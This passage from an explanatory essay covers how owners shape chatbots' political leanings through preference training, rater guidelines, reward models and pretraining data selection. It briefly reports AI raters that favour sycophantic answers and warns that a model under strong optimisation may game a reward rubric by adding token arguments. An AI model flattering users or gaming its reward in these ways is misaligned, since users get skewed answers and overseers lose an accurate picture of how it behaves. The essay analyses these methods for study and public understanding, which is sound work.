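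The divergence is the average of log(π ÷ π_ref), where π is the probability that the chatbot now gives an answer and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. The developer sets *β*, the price of moving away. The best possible solution is

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(*r*(answer) ÷ *β*)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For any two answers this becomes

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) ÷ *β*)

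If the chatbot originally wrote A and B equally often and *β* is 0.5, the gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 5.4, which raises A's share from 50% to about 84%. So when 70% of raters follow the rule, the chatbot gives the favoured answer about 84% of the time.

The size of this amplification depends on *β*. Raters who split 70 to 30 give odds of 7 to 3, and training raises that ratio to the power 1/*β*. The table shows the result for these raters and two starting points.

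| *β* | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share, starting from 50% | A's share, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 60% | 7% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 99% | 78% |

When *β* is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. With a smaller *β* it exaggerates the split, so users may get nearly the same opinion every time on a question that divided the raters. The last column shows that an answer the reference model rarely wrote can remain uncommon even if raters prefer it.

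These figures describe an ideal case with only two possible answers. In practice, training stops before it reaches the optimum, thousands of possible answers compete, and the reward model makes mistakes. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' choices. They use the same formula in reverse, calculating the reward gap from the change in the chatbot's odds of giving one answer over the other, so changing the guidelines works the same way.

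### AI raters and written constitutions

A language model can do the rating instead of people. According to *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, an article about OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's engineers write a list of principles, or "constitution", for a method called Constitutional AI. It includes lines such as "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless". A model uses the principles to pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains on its choices as if people had made them.

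This mainly lets an owner make changes faster. Human raters have to learn a new rule and then judge new pairs, which takes time and money. An AI rater can re-judge all the stored pairs as soon as someone edits the constitution.

But an AI rater may not apply the text as intended. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, gave three open models the full constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude and had them rank sets of answers by it. The constitution discourages sycophancy, or bending a judgement towards what the user wants to hear. After the researchers accounted for the answers' other qualities, Google's Gemma 3 still favoured sycophantic answers, Alibaba's Qwen3 was close to neutral, and only OpenAI's GPT-OSS ranked them lower. A single AI rater could repeat the same misreading across the whole dataset, whereas human raters might misread a rule in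 different ways, so that their errors partly cancel out.

### xAI's instructions to its tutors

xAI calls its raters "tutors". In February 2025 Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described the document that new tutors had to read, drawing on internal papers and conversations with seven current and former employees. The document listed ten principles for rating Grok's answers. Among other things, tutors were to favour answers that showed no bias, did not simply accept popular narratives and did not "moralize, preach, or judge". xAI also told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was to avoid racism, Islamophobia, antisemitism and political or climate "activism" unless a user brought them up.

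Such principles leave a lot to the rater's judgment, so the sample answers in the document probably mattered more. xAI labelled each a shining example or a violation. According to xAI, Grok should answer "a hard yes" to any question about whether white people can be affected by racism, and a reply about the effects of racism on marginalised groups was a violation. xAI also said that a reply about the US "border crisis" should have included more about public criticism of the government's efforts.

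Another violation was an answer about "Disney's diversity quota", which Grok said "could be beneficial in creating meaningful representation". xAI objected that Grok had discussed Disney's characters and stories but not its workforce, and that it had claimed to have no personal opinions while stating one. The first objection depends on what the rater thinks the question was about, and the second would apply equally to a conservative opinion.

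xAI told tutors that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but should also avoid claiming that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not". Tutors should therefore mark down a one-sided answer if both sides have a case, and a balanced answer if only one does. Deciding which applies is the political part of the job, and tutors had the sample answers to guide them.

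In late 2024 xAI also started a project on "political neutrality". Tutors challenged Grok on subjects such as feminism, socialism and gender identity and adjusted its replies. They watched for terms like "LGBTQ+" that the user had not brought up, and encouraged Grok to be open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

Four workers told Business Insider that the methods appeared to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, and one spoke of training "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another worker, who had done similar work before, called it "very normal". xAI did not respond to the outlet's request for comment.

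In the summer of 2025, Grok without xAI's usual instructions still answered much like its rivals, so if these ratings pushed it to the right, the effect on its weights was hard to see at first. Political comparisons may have been a small part of the training, or the rest of the training may have outweighed them. Nobody outside xAI can check, because that would require comparing Grok with a second version trained without the rules.

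### OpenAI's rules on contested topics

OpenAI published part of its rater guidelines in February 2023, after users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains that some guidance was specific, such as "do not complete requests for illegal content", and some was general, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Reviewers were not to favour any political group, and the company described any remaining bias as "bugs, not features". It also held weekly meetings with reviewers to answer questions about the guidance.

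The guidelines made an exception for users who asked for a one-sided answer. The blogger Boucher quotes an example in which the chatbot should respond to a request for "an argument for using more fossil fuels" by supplying one "without qualifiers". When Boucher tried the request, ChatGPT first said that it could not take a position on a controversial issue, then offered arguments that other people had made, and finished with a passage that began "However". A rater who followed the fossil-fuel example should have marked this answer down, but one who had the general rule about controversial topics in mind might have rewarded it. Boucher tried only once, and OpenAI may not yet have trained ChatGPT on the example, but the result illustrates how a model can learn a general rule and apply it where a more specific one should have taken precedence.

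OpenAI later set out its standards in the Model Spec, which had grown to 187 pages by February 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists its rules, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". Together these two keep the 2023 division, under which the chatbot should not take a side unprompted but should argue any side on request. Both are "user-level" rules, which rank below the instructions of a company that builds its own product on the model. A separate rule forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

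The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) confirms that the company trains its models towards these principles. It also acknowledges that the public text may leave out details and that the models in use did not yet fully follow it. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) called the document its "formal framework for model behavior", and the company issued another version on 18 August. The Model Spec therefore shows what OpenAI is aiming for, but not every instruction its raters receive or how closely ChatGPT follows the document.

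OpenAI's political-bias test shows more concretely how a rater might apply the rules. Its AI grader marks down answers that cover only one side when several are legitimate. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* objects that the company never defines "bias" and instead lists behaviours it wants to stop.

The xAI and OpenAI rules differ in tone, but both depend on judging which questions have more than one legitimate side. Two raters could accept the same guidelines and still disagree about whether the human causes of climate change are open to debate. One would then penalise a reply for leaving out the sceptics, and the other for including them. An owner could shift a chatbot's lean without changing the statement on neutrality, by moving a few topics from the "contested" list to the "settled" one or by adding a sample answer that implies the move.

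### Leans that no rule asked for

Preference training can also shift a chatbot's politics without its developer intending it. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion surveys. Models with later training tended to lean more to the left than models that had only been pretrained. Developers intended the later training to make models helpful, harmless and truthful all at once, so the comparison could not show which aim caused the difference, or whether the raters themselves did. OpenAI had acknowledged that year that its reviewers' backgrounds could be a source of bias.

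#### Training for truth

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tried to isolate the effect of truthfulness. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic and in a similar style. They first scored the statements with three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

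The researchers then trained their own reward models only on true and false statements. They trained three sizes of an open model called Pythia on each of four datasets, which covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning political statements higher than right-leaning ones. Larger models usually leaned further left.

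The researchers removed political content from the datasets before training, so it is unlikely to explain the result. An audit had found such content in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. The researchers also checked whether style could be the cause. If false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, for example, a reward model might score them similarly. They trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. Its scores resembled the larger models' political lean on the dataset of everyday facts but not on the other three, so style explains little of the result.

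The lean depended strongly on the topic. The table shows how much higher the right-leaning statements scored than the left-leaning ones, based on sums of the coefficients from Fulay and colleagues' regression. Negative numbers mean the left-leaning statements scored higher. The two kinds of reward model use different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Reward models trained for truth |
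|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Minimum wage | −0.60 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

On climate change, a reward for truth might favour the left-leaning statement because the scientific evidence supports it. That explanation works less well for labor unions, where the disagreement is mostly about values. A reward model is built from a pretrained language model and may inherit its political associations, which training on facts could then bring out. The test statements are another possible cause, because GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like plain fact. Fulay and colleagues do not settle on a cause. They tested only reward models, so they did not measure how much a chatbot's political opinions would shift if a developer trained it on these scores.

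#### Whose opinions score highest

In a related study, Elle measured how well seven open reward models represented the opinions of 60 groups of Americans. Fulay and colleagues had also tested at least two of these models. Elle had each model score every answer option to 493 Pew Research Center survey questions, then converted the scores for each question into percentages, as if the model were a population answering the survey. The closer these percentages were to a group's real answers in the Pew data, the better the model represented that group.

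Reward models differed widely in how well they matched people overall, but much less in which groups they matched best. The models' rankings of groups, from best match to worst, had an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings), and 0.83 for groups defined by political party. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They did worse with some religious groups and with people at the ideological extremes.

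This is hard to reconcile with a general left lean, but the difference may come from the method. A reward model that scores all the options similarly will produce evenly spread percentages, which resemble the answers of any group whose members disagree. People at the ideological extremes tend to agree among themselves, so such a model would match them badly whatever its politics. Elle's ranking could therefore partly reflect how divided each group is. Fulay and colleagues compared left and right directly, so their result is better evidence about lean, though only for AI-written statements.

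Elle also tried prompting the reward models to favour a particular group's preferences, and found no evidence that this overcame their existing biases. Finished chatbots, by contrast, readily change position when a system prompt gives them a persona. To change a reward model's politics, an owner probably has to train it on different choices.

#### Biased choices in, biased answers out

None of these studies followed a bias from the raters to the trained model, but Gaebler and colleagues did so for gender. They took 400 choices between two job recommendations for a named person, one in an occupation dominated by women and the other in one dominated by men. They reversed a growing share of the choices that went against the stereotype, trained ordinary reward models on the altered data, and used those models to select training answers for three chatbots.

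The more choices the researchers had reversed, the more often the chatbots recommended stereotypical jobs. Their film recommendations also became more stereotypical, although the training had not included films. A political slant among raters might spread in the same way, but the experiment did not cover politics.

### A reward with an adjustable political lean

An ordinary reward model produces a single score, and even its developer can't easily tell how much of that score comes from politics. In the main part of their study, published in September 2026, Gaebler and colleagues built a reward model with a separate number for political lean, which they could raise or lower.

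The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 convert Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, such as overstating certainty, with a scale for scoring it. About 60% of the items concern being helpful or avoiding harm. The first version had a single item for political balance, which could not have distinguished an answer that argues both sides well from one that argues neither. The researchers replaced it with two items, one for how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments and one for right-leaning arguments.

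The experiments used only 89 of the items because many rarely applied to the test questions. The three open models that had ranked answers by the constitution, each with 12 to 20 billion parameters, also scored the answers on these items. The researchers then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that handles rankings of more than two answers. This gave each item a weight, and an answer's reward was the weighted sum of its scores.

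To this they added a political coefficient, here called *c*:

new reward = original reward + (*c* ÷ 2) × *s* × (right-leaning score − left-leaning score)

The number *s* is the standard deviation of the original rewards. If two answers have the same original reward, but one scores a point higher for right-leaning arguments and a point lower for left-leaning arguments, the formula puts that answer ahead by *c* × *s*. It leads by one standard deviation when *c* is 1 and trails by one when *c* is −1. The researchers used values of *c* from −3 to 3. They also tried two extreme settings in which the political scores took priority and the rest of the rubric only broke ties.

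GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics, split equally among left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wording. Most took the form "What do you think about stricter gun control?" The researchers held out seven topics, including abortion, guns, climate and race, and trained on the other 18. Each training question had a pool of answers that varied in how strongly they argued each side. For each value of *c*, the researchers picked the highest-reward answer to each of 1,000 questions and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on those answers, along with answers to harmful requests and some general examples. They kept the questions, answer pools and training settings the same for every value of *c*.

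GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each new answer better, on a scale from −3 to +3. Raising *c* made all three models' answers more conservative, including on the seven topics they had not trained on. Between the lowest and highest settings, the models covered a range similar to that of existing open and commercial models that answered the same questions. Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of that range.

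#### Side effects

Changing *c* had little effect on harmfulness, which the researchers measured by how far the models complied with harmful requests. But raising a second coefficient, which rewards helpfulness, made some models more liberal, especially the versions of Gemma with a strong conservative setting. Gaebler and colleagues consider some overlap natural because judgements about harm are partly political.

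Scores on tests of general knowledge and following instructions, with 200 questions each, were broadly stable across the political settings, though some trained models did worse than the originals. On following instructions, Gemma generally improved while Qwen and GPT-OSS declined, whatever their political setting. A check of general ability would not have revealed the political change, as with the models that Graham and colleagues trained on economics.

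The harmfulness test used harmful requests, not political questions, so it can't show whether the strongest settings produced extreme political claims like those Graham and colleagues found.

#### Limits

Gaebler and colleagues note that they adjusted only a few of the rubric's dimensions and that the results depend on the quality of the items and the accuracy of the scoring. An owner can't directly control a behaviour that the rubric omits, and training may push the model towards it as a by-product. They also ran the training only once per setting.

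Their most important reservation is that the models were trained to imitate answers selected from a fixed pool by their reward scores. In full preference training, a model keeps writing new answers and the developer keeps rewarding the best, which optimizes the model much more strongly for the reward. The model may then learn to score well without doing what the rubric intends, for example by adding a token right-leaning argument to every answer.

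The pools also made the task easier. The researchers had told the models to write answers with a given slant, because repeated answers to the same plain question often barely differ. This brings the experiment close to fine-tuning on opinions selected by the reward. A developer who relied on the model's spontaneous answers would have fewer partisan ones to reward. By the formula for the optimum, answers that the reference model rarely gives also become more common only slowly.

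The method is practical for an owner because the ratings are reusable. Gaebler and colleagues scored each answer once and used the same scores for every value of *c*, the coefficient that sets the political lean, so a new setting required only a new selection of answers and a short training run. The company's staff could tell the lean from *c*, but users would learn of it only if the company published the value or someone leaked it.

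## Selecting the pretraining data

Fine-tuning examples and rater guidelines adjust a model that has already learned from billions or trillions of tokens of text. An owner can also change that text, and so change the political associations the model has before later training begins.

### Four ways to change a corpus

The bluntest method is to drop sources. The Latvian company Tilde did this for openly political reasons when it trained TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the researchers removed blacklisted websites, including Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. They then sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 topic groups and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5% of the Russian documents. They reasoned that Russian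 law punishes dissent on these subjects, so most Russian pages about them give the state's view. A topic filter also deletes any dissent, and the researchers concede that the model may miss some social and cultural nuance. They did not test how the filters changed the model's political answers.

An owner can also change how often the training program repeats each source. If source *i* has *n*ᵢ tokens and the program shows it *r*ᵢ times, then

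share of source *i* = *n*ᵢ*r*ᵢ ÷ Σ *n*ⱼ*r*ⱼ

OpenAI showed GPT-3 Wikipedia up to six times more than other datasets because it considered Wikipedia higher in quality, according to Snoswell in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*. If a developer showed a model an encyclopedia six times and everything else once, an encyclopedia that makes up 1% of the corpus would make up 5.7% of the training text.

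Rewriting pages shifts the balance of a corpus more than dropping them. Suppose a corpus has 60 pages in favour of a higher minimum wage and 40 against. Dropping 20 of the supporting pages leaves 40 on each side. If another model instead rewrites those 20 pages to oppose the increase, the balance becomes 40 to 60. But one copy of the rewriting model, working at 5,000 tokens a second, would need more than six years to rewrite a trillion tokens, so the owner would have to run many copies at once. Every rewritten page would also contain some of the model's own habits and errors.

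Finally, an owner can have a model write documents that argue for a position, then add them late in pretraining. A billion tokens of such text is only 0.1% of a trillion-token corpus, but it is 1% of the last 100 billion tokens, and little text follows to dilute it. Developers already change the data mixture towards the end of pretraining for other reasons. Tilde, for example, weighted the languages in its data more equally in the last quarter of the run.

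### Why a new corpus takes months

A rough rule for the computation in pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

TildeOpen has 30 billion parameters and learned from two trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × 30 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²³ operations. Bergmanis and colleagues report about 1.5 million GPU-hours on 768 chips, or roughly 81 days if all the chips ran the whole time. By contrast, Graham and colleagues needed about five minutes to fine-tune each version of Gemma.

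TildeOpen is a modest model by current standards. Training a model with ten times as many weights on ten times as much text would take a hundred times the computation, though an owner with more chips could finish sooner. In 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train its V3 model, which it valued at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. The companies behind the leading chatbots generally don't publish how long their largest training runs take or how much they cost.

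Pretraining is only part of the delay. The owner has to prepare the corpus beforehand and repeat the fine-tuning, preference training and safety tests afterwards, because the earlier rounds were done on a different set of weights. The expense also makes mistakes hard to avoid. Bergmanis and colleagues could not afford to train comparison models to find out what each of their choices did.

A cheaper option is continued pretraining, in which the owner trains an existing model on more text of the chosen kind. Most of the experiments on political data use this method, so they test the effect of adding text, not of selecting the whole corpus.

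### Partisan news and forum posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. They first removed potentially hateful posts. After the training, they placed the models on the Political Compass. RoBERTa fills gaps in sentences and doesn't write replies, so they gave it "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

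Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. In the most striking shift, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, from the authoritarian half to the libertarian half. Most shifts were much smaller. The Reddit collections moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points on that axis, and the news collections by 0.64. Training it on more partisan text and for longer did not push it to the extremes.

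Feng and colleagues suggest that the political lean from a model's original pretraining is hard to change. If so, the first corpus seems important and later additions seem to have little effect. But neither model went through the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a language model into a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the shifts would have lasted through those stages.

### News scripted by the Chinese state

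A study in *Nature* added that missing stage. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen relatively little Chinese. They used three kinds of Chinese text:

- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic and date;
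- a random sample of ordinary web pages.

After each round they gave the model standard English-language post-training, then asked it in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. With only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had the same effect, but weaker. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news described China as a democracy, not an autocracy, while the version trained on web pages still described it as an autocracy.

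This is the best evidence that politically selected text can affect a model's answers even after later training. But the later training was a mild test, because it was in English and did not try to correct the model's views on China. Llama 2's lack of Chinese text probably increased the effect of each new article. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

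The slant also appeared in other languages, especially those that share written characters with simplified Chinese. It was strong in traditional Chinese, weaker in Japanese and weaker still in Korean.

An owner may also find such material hard to remove. Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, and found that 1.64% of its Chinese documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned certain leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a blacklist of those sites would have missed most of the matches.

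### The political balance of open corpora

English-language corpora also have some mix of left- and right-leaning text, even when nobody has chosen it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of three open model families and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also measured how closely each model's positions on eight policy issues matched those in its training text.

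| Training text | Model and stage | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Ratio | Correlation with the model's positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
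| SFT mix | OLMo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The true left-leaning shares may be higher, because the labelling models tended to label left-leaning documents as neutral. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets pointed the same way for three of the four pretraining collections.

To find the models' positions, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, with varied wording. For the documents, they calculated

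position = (supporting − opposing) ÷ (supporting + opposing)

so 60 documents for a policy and 40 against would give +0.2. Both the models and the documents tended to favour a larger welfare state and stronger environmental protection, and to oppose tighter immigration rules, although Pythia slightly favoured the tighter rules.

Ceron and colleagues stress that the correlations don't show that the text caused the models' positions. The positions in the four pretraining collections also correlate with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model would match another developer's collection nearly as well as its own. To show that selection matters, researchers would need models trained on collections that differ politically much more than these four do.

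Right after pretraining, OLMo 3 already held weaker versions of its later positions, which suggests that pretraining set their direction. But its fine-tuning data leaned the same way even more strongly, so the study can't show which stage would determine the model's positions if their data leaned in different directions.

By these counts, an owner could equalise the number of left- and right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 by repeating each right-leaning one about 1.77 times, which would lengthen the corpus by less than 2%. Nobody has tested whether this would move the model's answers to the centre.

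### What reward models inherit

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a conflict between pretraining and later training more directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*. They examined ten leading open reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

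Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about communion, or ties with other people, such as "love" and "family". When one developer trained both kinds on the same preference data, the Llama version still scored forms of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words, before any later training.

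They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and the same choices between answers. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. In their experiments, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome most of it. The result depended on the models and the method, though. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs, and two reward models that other researchers had trained by a different method still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000.

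An owner who writes new rater guidelines may therefore get different results from different base models. The finding also gives some support to the idea that Fulay and colleagues' reward models inherited their political lean. But Christian and colleagues tested preferences between words about values, such as "freedom" and "love", rather than positions on political issues such as taxes. Llama and Gemma also differ in more than their training text, so the experiment traces the gap to the base models but doesn't show which documents, if any, produced it.

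### From small models to large ones

The experiments that changed the training text used models far smaller than the leading chatbots, and the amounts of text they used don't apply directly to those chatbots. If Waight and colleagues' 6,400 articles averaged 1,000 tokens, they would make up about 0.0003% of TildeOpen's training text. Mixed into a corpus of that size, they would probably have much less effect than they did when added at the end of Llama 2's pretraining.

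There is better evidence that such influences don't simply disappear as models get larger. Christian and colleagues compared Llama models of 1 to 70 billion weights with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion. The difference between "freedom" and "love" appeared in all 21 pairs and generally increased with model size.

Waight and colleagues couldn't change the training text of commercial models, so they asked the models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. People who compared GPT-3.5's answers, without knowing which was which, judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. With an AI judge, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. For questions that were not about China, people chose the answer to the question in Chinese about half the time. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output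 of US-based LLMs* reports a similar pattern for the newer GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The less free a country's media, the more often answers in its language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English.

These audits are consistent with the experiment on Llama 2, but they can't isolate the cause. Chinese writing may be more favourable to China even where the state didn't influence it, and companies may train their models differently in different languages.

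Other researchers have removed text before pretraining and then tried to undo the effect. Christian and colleagues cite two such studies, which found that filtering harmful material out of the corpus reduced the risks from adversarial attacks. Political opinions are probably harder to filter out, because a model can infer a missing opinion from related ones and from arguments against it.

### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

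In June 2025 Elon Musk announced on X that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge". The model would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. The plan would combine rewriting, deletion and synthetic text on a far larger scale than any of the experiments.

xAI released Grok 4 less than three weeks later, too soon for the company to have rewritten a full corpus and pretrained a model on it. After Grok's antisemitic posts that July, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model. He promised that the next one would learn from more carefully selected data.

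Snoswell reports that Musk has described some of xAI's data selection, including work to improve Grok's legal knowledge and the removal of text written by language models. Removing that text is hard to reconcile with using a corpus rewritten by Grok, unless xAI exempted its own output. Musk also asked X users for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Snoswell notes that nobody outside the company knows whether xAI used the replies.

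None of this confirms that xAI completed the rewritten corpus or trained a released model on it. Grok's answers can't show whether it did, either. Grok 4.3 leaned slightly right on economics in Bućan and colleagues' audit, but new pretraining data, fine-tuning or different rater guidelines could each explain that.

### Corpora under state rules

In China, the state sets rules for selecting training data. The country's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to use lawful sources and to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. A February 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee directs developers to check each source before collecting it and to reject it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. Such content includes incitement to subvert state power and threats to national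 unity.

The threshold applies to the source as a whole. If 60 of 1,000 sampled pages from a foreign newspaper broke the rules, the developer would have to leave out the other 940 as well, including those on sport and science. If only 40 did, the developer could keep the newspaper but would still have to filter it. Censorship also removes much criticism from the Chinese web before any developer collects it.

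It is unclear how much these corpus rules change chatbots' answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes a broader duty on companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Companies can also meet that duty by training the model to refuse or by filtering its replies. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes a similar point about models from any region. Training data, supported languages and moderation policies all depend on where a company works, and outsiders can't easily separate their effects.

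European law restricts training text too, though much more narrowly. Bergmanis and colleagues regard removing sanctioned Russian outlets as a legal obligation, but they chose to delete whole topics from the remaining Russian text.

State influence on a corpus is greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in western China. Keeping those pages would pass on the state's account, but dropping them would remove a large part of the Uyghur text a model could learn from.

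### Is data selection the deepest lever?

The argument that it is has four premises:

1. A model learns most of its associations between facts, arguments and opinions in pretraining.
2. An owner can change the corpus enough to change those associations.
3. Later training adjusts the associations without erasing them.
4. The other levers work through them, since a persona or a fine-tuning example can only draw on what the model has learned to connect.

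If all four hold, a change to the corpus affects the chatbot's answers and also its response to every later intervention.

The amount of text involved supports the claim that a model learns associations between topics in pretraining. TildeOpen was pretrained on two trillion tokens, whereas Graham and colleagues used only 200 answers. Those answers shifted GPT-4.1's opinions on other topics, probably only because the model already connected those topics with economics.

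There is good evidence that an owner can change the associations for a narrow subject in a language with little text, as with Llama 2 and China. The evidence is much weaker for English-language politics. Feng and colleagues mostly found small shifts, and the corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined contained similar political positions even though their developers had filtered them differently. Those developers were not trying to change the politics, however, so a deliberate attempt might achieve more.

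The gap between the Llama and Gemma reward models persisted after both were trained on the same tens of thousands of choices, but enough preference data could close most of it. Later training can therefore overcome what a model learned in pretraining, but it takes a lot of data.

The main objection is that a corpus of trillions of tokens contains every political view, so later training and instructions determine which one the chatbot expresses. Bućan and colleagues' results with personas support this, since the personas greatly shifted every model's political position regardless of its pretraining data. An owner who only wants a chatbot to argue for lower taxes doesn't need a new corpus.

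Even if the corpus includes a view, the model may seldom express it, because the balance of the corpus helps determine how often the model initially gives an answer. An answer that starts out rare can stay uncommon even when raters prefer it. The corpus also limits the facts a model can offer. An owner can use a system prompt to tell a chatbot to defend a policy, but if the owner has removed every study in the policy's favour from the corpus, the chatbot will have to argue without those studies unless retrieval supplies them.

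Data selection shapes a chatbot's defaults and its knowledge, while a system prompt gives an owner more direct control over which side it takes. A proper test of the data's effect would pretrain two large models from scratch on corpora that differed only in political balance, give both the same later training, and compare their answers with and without personas. Even with models the size of TildeOpen, that would take about three million GPU-hours.

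## How long each change lasts

A change that takes longer to make doesn't necessarily last longer, though a new corpus takes an owner months and a new system prompt takes minutes. A change to a chatbot's opinions can last in three senses. It can survive a contrary instruction, such as a user telling a conservative chatbot to argue for socialism. It can survive further training by the owner or anyone else who has the weights. It can also carry over to a successor model.

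A change may last in one sense but not in another. The table shows how well we would expect each kind of change to last, given how it works.

| Lever | Contrary instruction | Further training | Successor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually overrides the user, but not an operator who can edit it | The text stays, though the model may respond to it differently | The owner can reuse the text, with uncertain effect |
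| Retrieval sources | The restriction stays, but users can paste in other text | The restriction stays | The owner can keep the same restriction |
| Fine-tuning | The opinion probably gives way to a strong persona | The opinion may fade | The opinion disappears unless the owner repeats the training |
| Rater guidelines | As for fine-tuning | As for fine-tuning | The owner can reuse the ratings but must train again |
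| Pretraining data | The default opinion gives way, but missing facts stay missing | The opinion fades slowly | The opinion returns if the owner reuses the corpus |

### Contrary instructions

The best evidence on opinions in the weights is the audit by Bućan and colleagues, in which all seven chatbots abandoned their usual positions when given a persona that required it. But those positions came from ordinary training, and an opinion that an owner deliberately trained in might be harder to override. Paschalides and colleagues combined fine-tuning with instructions, but both pushed the chatbot towards the same position, so the result doesn't show which would prevail if they conflicted. A direct test would fine-tune a chatbot on right-wing answers, give it left-wing personas of increasing strength, and record how strong the persona had to be before the answers became left-wing.

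The closest available evidence is about suppressed answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 English questions that R1 suppressed, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen Square protests, after removing any that three other models had flagged as unsafe. R1 recited a stock statement favourable to China in 97% of cases and refused to answer in the rest. It did this even when people ran it on their own computers, so the behaviour was in the weights.

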